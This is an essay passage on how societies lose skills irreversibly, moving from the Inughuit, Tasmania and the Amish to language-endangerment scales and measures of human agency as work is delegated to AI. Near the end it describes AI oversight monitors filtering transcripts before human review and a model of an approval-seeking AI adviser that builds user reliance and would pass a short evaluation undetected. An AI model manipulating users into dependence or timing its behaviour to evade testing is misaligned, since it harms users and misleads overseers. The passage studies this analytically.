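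The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears when Europeans met them in the 1810s. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, report that these tools were already missing by 1817. This date conflicts with one explanation of the loss, which is that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make the tools, and that their relatives buried their tools with them. The loss may have happened not long before 1817, since *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) argues from radiocarbon dates on a surviving kayak that people in the area went on kayaking until shortly before the colonial period.

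The Inughuit had good reason to want these tools back. Without kayaks they could hunt sea animals only from the ice, so in spring they had to catch enough for the whole summer. They rarely caught the fish in their streams or the reindeer on their land. They remembered that kayaks existed but couldn't make one. One explorer counted 140 people in the region in the 1850s and another counted about 100 in the early 1860s, though epidemics brought by foreigners probably caused part of this decline.

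About sixteen Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, then arrived. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after killing two people (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues 2018, *Living in an oasis*). One of the newcomers, still alive in 1903, described teaching the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows, spear fish and make snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The newcomers adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than theirs. The first new kayaks were large and broad, like those of Baffin Island, but later ones were more like the slimmer West Greenland type.

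Sixteen visitors restored skills that the Inughuit had been unable to recover for more than forty years. They came because of a murder, and they could help only because Inuit elsewhere had kept those skills.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, and its people had no outside contact for about ten thousand years. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that they gradually lost complex skills because too few of them remained in contact with one another. Bone tools became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and disappeared around 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had hundreds more.

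In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but they vary by an amount β, and occasionally a learner does better than the model. With more learners, it is more likely that someone will. If N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if this is positive and deteriorates if it is negative, so the threshold is N = e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill for which α is seven times β needs about 620 learners, while a harder one, with α eight times β, needs about 1,670. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a typical skill, so people there could have kept the easier skill and lost the harder one. Nobody has measured α or β for real Tasmanian tools, so these ratios are only illustrations.

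Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the effect disappears if people copy their parents or the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that it returns, more slowly, if people copy the most skilled even some of the time. They add that the number of people who share knowledge matters, and that this number may be very different from the one in a census.

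The wider evidence on population size and cultural complexity is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, but studies of hunter-gatherers have not found this pattern. In a paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes improved over successive groups when each person could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. The same paper notes that Tasmanians still made stone tools, clothes and canoes, which were more complex than the bone tools they had lost.

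Even the most striking Tasmanian loss, that of fishing, is uncertain. Fish bones disappear from the island's sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them, with evident disgust, although they accepted other gifts. This looks like a loss that nobody wanted to reverse, but Henrich cites an alternative view that the bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished.

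Neither the Inughuit nor the Tasmanians chose to lose their skills, so neither case is evidence about consent. But if Henrich is right, they suggest that even a large country could lose a skill by delegating it until few people still practise it. If only 300 surgeons in a nation of sixty million still operated without AI, the pool of learners for that skill would be smaller than Tasmania's was. Textbooks and videos would make the skill easier to copy, so fewer surgeons would be needed to preserve it, but surgeons also learn a great deal by working alongside other surgeons.

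### How the Amish choose technologies

The Amish decide together which technologies to accept. Each church district, usually of twenty to forty families, has its own rules, and members reaffirm them twice a year before communion. Some families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had home telephones in the early 1900s, but the church banned them around 1910, partly because people used them to gossip. Many districts later allowed a shared telephone in a hut away from the house. A district can therefore try a device and give it up while members still remember how to live without it.

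The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that there are more than 400,000 Amish and that at least 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults. Stricter groups often keep more of their children. In a study of Holmes County, Ohio, one of the stricter groups kept over 90 per cent, while the New Order Amish, who allow more technology, kept about 60 per cent.

These impressive figures reflect the difficulty of leaving as well as approval. Young people can leave before baptism without being shunned, but they have eight years of schooling and few friends outside the community. If they leave after baptism, their own relatives may refuse to eat at the same table with them.

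Amish independence also relies on other people. The Supreme Court lets Amish children leave school early, and Congress exempted most self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965. The Amish go to ordinary hospitals, hire drivers, buy diesel engines and sell furniture to outsiders. They have been able to refuse many machines because outsiders still wanted what they made. If AI-run factories could make a better table for a tenth of the price, some districts would face a harder choice than whether to allow telephones.

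Other people may one day be glad that the Amish refused. If farmers elsewhere ever had to work with horses again, the Amish could teach them, as the Baffin Islanders taught the Inughuit.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of such a reserve in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop a natural area. If people build on it and later learn that it was more valuable wild, they can't restore it, but if they wait, they can still build. The chance to learn before deciding gives them a reason to wait, even if they don't mind taking risks.

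Suppose keeping a skill takes 1 unit of effort, and there is a 30 per cent chance of learning that the skill is worth 10 units. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The expected net value of keeping it is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 units, and keeping it would be worthwhile at any chance above 10 per cent.

Now suppose that bringing the skill back into general use costs another 4. Doing so before anyone knows its value would be worth 3 − 4 = −1. Keeping it in reserve, and paying the 4 only if it proves valuable, is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 0.8. A society can therefore have good reason to preserve a skill even when bringing it back into general use isn't yet worthwhile, for instance by paying some accountants to keep accounts without AI.

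The option is worth less if people might be unable to act on what they learn. In the original example, if there were an even chance that they could still use the skill, the option's value would fall from 2 to 0.5. If they certainly couldn't use it, they would have given up 1 for nothing.

In practice nobody knows whether the chance is 30 per cent or 3 per cent, and the cost of keeping a skill usually recurs every year. Waiting can also be irreversible. If a country delays an AI system that would have found a cure, some patients will die before it arrives. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore most persuasive where people can adopt a system and cheaply keep the option to reverse that decision. It isn't a general case for refusing AI.

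### Which of these losses could happen to human agency

Some of what people know about running institutions could disappear completely. A tax office can archive its manuals, but a good magistrate may be unable to write down how she tells a frightened witness from a lying one. If no one sat beside her to learn, that knowledge would be lost when she retired.

Other knowledge might survive but be useless. Engineers in 2060 could have every manual for today's electricity grid and still be unable to run a grid that AI systems had redesigned several times. They might have to rebuild the old equipment before the manuals were any help. But AI could also make this kind of loss easier to reverse than it was for the Inughuit, because a system that ran the grid might be an excellent teacher. People would then depend on that system to teach them how to manage without it, and they would need some way to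 check the lessons.

At first, the most likely obstacle to restoring human control is probably the harm it would cause. A hospital that went back to human diagnosis might make more mistakes, which would harm patients. Voters could sincerely value human control and still refuse to accept that harm, just as many Irish people value Irish but speak English. They would have a good reason to refuse in any given year, but the harm from switching back would probably grow as the last experienced doctors retired.

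If people no longer wanted to make the important decisions, they might still be able to take them back, at least for a time. But being content would not preserve the skills needed to make those decisions, so a later generation that changed its mind could find it too difficult or impossible to take them back.

If successors replaced humans, human knowledge might survive. The successors could have every library and perhaps enough stored human cells to raise people again. But no human would be left to ask them to do it, and whether humans ever returned would depend on what the successors wanted.

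## Early signs that a loss is becoming irreversible

Keeping human control of a hospital or a tax office would be much easier than restoring it after the last experienced staff had retired, but people would have to notice in time that they were losing it. Linguists similarly have to judge which languages are in danger while many people still speak them.

### How linguists judge danger

Joshua Fishman set out the first widely used scale of language loss, which has eight stages, in his 1991 book *Reversing Language Shift*. At stage 1, people use the language in universities and national government, and at stage 8 only a few isolated old people still speak it. Fishman thought stage 6 mattered most, because families and neighbours still speak the language together and children learn it from them. At stage 7 there may be plenty of speakers with busy social lives, but they are too old to have children.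 He warned that schools and broadcasts would achieve little if families didn't speak the language at home, since teachers would have to start again with every generation.

In 2010 the linguists Paul Lewis and Gary Simons expanded the Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale to thirteen levels. The expanded scale, EGIDS, covers every language from English to those with no speakers left, and is most detailed around the point where parents stop passing a language on to their children.

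| EGIDS level | Who speaks the language |
|---|---|
| 6a Vigorous | All generations, and children learn it at home |
| 6b Threatened | All generations, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 Shifting | Parents, who don't pass it on |
| 8a Moribund | Only grandparents and older people |
| 8b Nearly extinct | Only grandparents and older people, who rarely have a chance to use it |
| 9 Dormant | Nobody fluently, though a community still identifies with it |

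On this scale, Taiap was at about level 7 in 1987, and Wampanoag was at level 9 before its revival.

UNESCO's nine factors for assessing a language's vitality also begin with transmission from one generation to the next. The others are the number of speakers, their share of the population, where people use the language, its use in new media, teaching materials, government policy, the community's attitudes and the quality of the documentation. Several of these can look healthy long after most children have stopped learning the language at home, as they do for Irish.

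### Why headcounts mislead

Suppose everyone in a village lives to 75. Parents have stopped passing on the old language, and the youngest fluent speaker is 10. The village will still have speakers for another 65 years.

| Years from now | Age of youngest speaker | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 867 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 35 | 45 | 400 |
| 50 | 60 | 200 |
| 65 | 75 | 0 |

For the first twenty years, a visitor would hear adults speaking the language everywhere. After 35 years, 400 people still speak it, but hardly any are young enough to raise children of their own in it. From then on, recovery would depend on older people teaching other people's children, as in the Māori language nests. If lifespans rose to 85, the language would last another ten years without gaining any speakers.

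The number of people who speak a language mostly reflects whether parents passed it on decades ago. The age of the youngest speakers is a much earlier sign of loss, and Gal used a similar age pattern to infer language shift in Oberwart. But it can raise a false alarm, because in some places young people start speaking the local language only as adults.

People also tend to stop using a language in some settings long before others. A child who hears it only in church can't learn to haggle or flirt in it, so even families that mean to keep the language pass on less of it.

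Headcounts of a language's speakers often include people who speak it only partly. Nancy Dorian, studying Scottish Gaelic in the 1970s, called such people semi-speakers. They understood nearly everything, knew how to respond in conversation and could often pass as fluent, but when she asked them to translate sentences, many made grammatical mistakes that older speakers did not. A census asking whether they spoke Gaelic would probably have counted them all.

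### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a more general warning sign called critical slowing down. A stable system recovers after a small disturbance, and for many kinds of tipping point, recovery slows as the tipping point gets closer.

If a disturbance shrinks at a rate λ per year, a fraction e^(−λt) of it remains after t years. Half of the disturbance is gone after one year if λ is 0.7, and after about seven years if λ is 0.1. At the tipping point, λ reaches zero and the system no longer recovers.

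Researchers who can't disturb a system on purpose can look at its ordinary fluctuations instead. When the recovery rate λ falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the correlation between one year's value and the next rises from about 0.5 to 0.9, because the effect of each shock lasts longer. If the shocks stay the same size, the variance of the fluctuations also becomes seven times as large.

Researchers have detected early warning signs of collapse or major change in some living systems. Veraart and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, exposed cyanobacteria to increasing light and repeatedly diluted them. The population recovered from dilution more slowly as it approached collapse. Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, gradually added predatory fish to a lake and detected warning signs more than a year before its food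 web had finished changing.

False alarms are common, though. Fluctuations may grow because the shocks have become larger, and a system can recover slowly without being near any threshold. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that sometimes collapsed by pure chance. When they selected only the populations that collapsed, many appeared to show warning signs, although none had been approaching a tipping point. Someone who studies only languages that died could likewise infer a tipping point where there was none.

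A sudden shock can also end a stable system without warning, as the gold rush may have done in Kanjimei. The method needs a long series of measurements, and a census every ten years gives only twelve figures in more than a century, far too few to show that a correlation has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

Slower recovery from small disturbances might be a faint signal even with perfect data. In Abrams and Strogatz's model, a town where nearly everyone speaks the old language recovers from a very small disturbance at a rate of about cs, where c is the speed constant and s is the language's status. If status falls from 0.45 to 0.40, recovery slows by only a ninth, but the share of people who must speak the language for it to survive rises from 66 to 79 per cent. The method doesn't apply to a town that is already losing speakers, because such a town isn't in balance.

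### Four signs for human agency

Linguists' tests suggest what to look for as people delegate to AI.

| For a language | For human agency | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Children don't learn it | New entrants don't learn to do a task unaided | The share of trainees who pass a test without AI |
| People stop using it in whole domains | AI takes over whole areas of decision-making | The share of decisions that people still make |
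| Parents can't get schools to teach it | People can't contest or reverse a decision | How often human reviewers catch planted errors |
| Revival classes produce no everyday speakers | Trial returns to human control fail | How long staff take to reach normal standards without AI |

Professions have a transmission lag too. If hospitals stopped teaching doctors to diagnose without AI, and the youngest doctor who had learned to do so was 30, some hospitals would have such doctors for another 35 years. But those doctors might lose the skill much sooner without practice, whereas an adult who stops using her first language usually keeps most of it for decades. Counting qualified doctors, like counting semi-speakers of a language, would then overstate how many still had the skill, so hospitals would have to test them.

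Losing a skill isn't always a cause for concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. The skills to watch most closely are those people would need to take back other decisions, such as weighing evidence, checking what an AI system has done and training the next generation of staff.

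Ordinary records also make it hard to tell whether people can contest decisions. If human reviewers overturn only 1 per cent of an AI system's decisions, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may approve whatever they see. An office could test this by adding known mistakes to the decisions under review. It would also need to check that someone has the authority to change a decision when a reviewer finds an error.

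Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content people still create and how common and deep human relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest checking whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes and using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They would also track AI's role in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

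Most of these measures show how far AI has spread, which is an imperfect guide to whether people could take back control. One company might let AI make 90 per cent of its major decisions and still have managers who could take over, while another at 30 per cent might have dismissed everyone who could. Complex laws are also an ambiguous sign, since most people couldn't understand the tax code before AI. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

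Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that a given process will take it away permanently. An occupied country may have almost no say in its own affairs but a good chance of regaining it. The village with 867 speakers still uses its language widely, but the language has poor prospects. Even a country with little influence and poor prospects may not have lost its influence permanently, since the estimate of its prospects may be wrong or an unlikely recovery may happen. They offer no calibrated scale for either quantity, but the distinction helps in interpreting the evidence on AI.

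### What people have already delegated

AI development is one of the clearest examples of a domain passing to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them and how companies divide their computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's estimate that its AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

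According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. AI is "leading" a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

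This is strong evidence of delegation, though the rise may overstate the change in people's daily work. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only when AI leads rather than collaborates, so many tasks just short of that threshold in February could have crossed it together. A Claude model's assessment of Claude's contribution might also be wrong.

Outsiders have had limited success in checking such claims publicly. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

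Anthropic's figures on oversight are relevant to whether people can contest what AI does. According to IT之家, an automated system monitored more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. What the reviewers see therefore depends heavily on which transcripts the monitors select. This doesn't show that people have lost control, because they can still choose to read others.

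None of this measures what Anthropic's staff could do without Claude. Anthropic acknowledges in a study of its own staff that AI raises questions about learning, mentorship and how they will keep their technical expertise. Outside the company, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People usually decided what to do and left Claude to decide how to do it. The more expertise people had, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This is encouraging as long as there are experts to give the instructions, but until recently most programmers became experts by writing code themselves.

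People also delegate outside programming. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on an analysis of about 250,000 conversations. People handed consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of them. A consequential task can still be easy to take back, so this figure is also evidence only of delegation.

### Delegation in private life

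Sharma and colleagues looked for a more worrying kind of reliance in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate whether each conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or lead her to act against her own values. In a validation test using a four-level scale, over 95 per cent of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's.

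Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. The paper reports that some people asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's words unchanged and regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

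Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed, so the trend is weaker evidence than the figures for December. Users rated conversations with these risks more favourably than average. But when people had apparently acted against their values as a result, their ratings were much lower.

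These findings show delegation and some immediate harm, but they can't show lost ability. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time, so they couldn't tell whether a woman who asked for a script used to write her own.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people accept an AI's answer. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an answer with hardly any scrutiny, as opposed to deliberately giving a tool a limited job, such as a sum. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used questions adapted from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

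Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern held under time pressure, and also when participants were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, which is worrying for anyone who relies on human reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes.

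The chatbot could still have been worth using. It raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If those effects stay the same, using it improves average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Trusting a generally reliable system may therefore be reasonable. The experiments show that people often fail to use their own judgement when AI is available, but they don't show that people have lost the ability to judge for themselves.

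People who use AI every day often feel that it gives them more agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One American business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her achieve much more in life, including escaping a religious cult.

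Some of these gains were the opposite of what the warning signs would predict. A father in Singapore used AI to learn about his son's autism and felt better able to judge the clinicians' expertise. But fewer people reported gains in dealing with complex systems and institutions than in tasks, thinking, emotions or relationships. A German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The participants were all daily users, so the study can't show how common such gains are among people who tried AI and gave it up. It also relied mainly on what people said about their own abilities. One man worried that he was "getting dumb" when he felt tempted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, but neither his worry nor other people's confidence reliably shows whether their abilities had changed.

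### Evidence of lost ability

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

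A drop of six percentage points in a few months is alarming if a decline in the doctors' skill caused it. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or working conditions may have caused the drop instead. The doctors were also much busier in the second period, when the centres carried out 1,382 examinations, with and without AI. The study is good evidence of a possible loss of skill, and a reason to test doctors regularly.

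Randomised trials give stronger evidence about learners. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the later harm.

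In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who only had it write the code.

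The students and programmers had learned less, rather than losing an ability they already had. This is closer to the failure of transmission that linguists look for. But the trials were short and covered particular tasks, and neither showed that a whole generation of programmers or mathematicians was failing to learn its trade. The results with the tutor that gave hints also suggest that the design of an AI system can make a large difference.

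The wider evidence is less certain. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites a finding that people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they navigated without it. The link appeared both at a single point in time and over three years. But the paper describes several findings of this kind as preliminary or correlational. People with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more, which could also produce the correlation.

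### Testing whether a loss is permanent

None of these studies shows that a loss is irreversible. Budzyń and colleagues didn't test whether the doctors regained their skill after a period without AI, and the trials of students and programmers didn't test whether extra teaching would close the gap. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if AI companies agree to slow development, which suggests that it doesn't think Claude's 26 per cent is beyond human control. It's uncertain whether competitors could reach such an agreement.

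A proper test of irreversibility would take the AI away, give people time and teaching, and see whether they recovered. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* predicts that people near its "surrender threshold" will take disproportionately longer to resume a task, which would resemble critical slowing down if the threshold exists. The paper also points out that people can lack a skill in an emergency even if they could later recover it. For example, a pilot who needs a month to relearn manual flying can't rely on it in an emergency before then.

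People can also recover their independence without recovering what it cost them to lose it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose reliance on an AI adviser grows with use. If ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, its next value is

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ how fast it fades. With η at 0.20 and δ at 0.05, she ends up following the advice 80 per cent of the time. If the messages stop building reliance, her rate of following advice halves in about fourteen rounds. But by then she may have sold her house or left her job on the adviser's recommendation, and becoming independent again doesn't undo that.

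The model shows how a short trial could miss the problem, though it isn't evidence about real users. In one example, an adviser rewarded for approval does best by simply answering questions if a session lasts fifteen rounds. If the session lasts sixteen, the adviser does better by building reliance first, so a regulator who tested it for fifteen rounds would see nothing wrong.

A tax office could test for this each year by having staff process a sample of old returns without AI and recording how long they took to reach the usual accuracy. If the time rose from two days in the first year to four in the third and nine in the fifth, the office still couldn't be sure that a tipping point was near, because the staff might have changed or the returns might have been harder. But it wouldn't need to be sure before responding, because a false alarm would mean paying for some unnecessary training,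 whereas ignoring a real one could leave the office with nobody able to do the work.

If staff still failed after months of good teaching, that would be much stronger evidence that the office couldn't recover on its own. It still wouldn't show that the loss was irreversible, because people elsewhere might have kept the skill. The Inughuit, for example, would have failed any test of boat-building until the arrival of the Baffin Islanders, who still had the skill.
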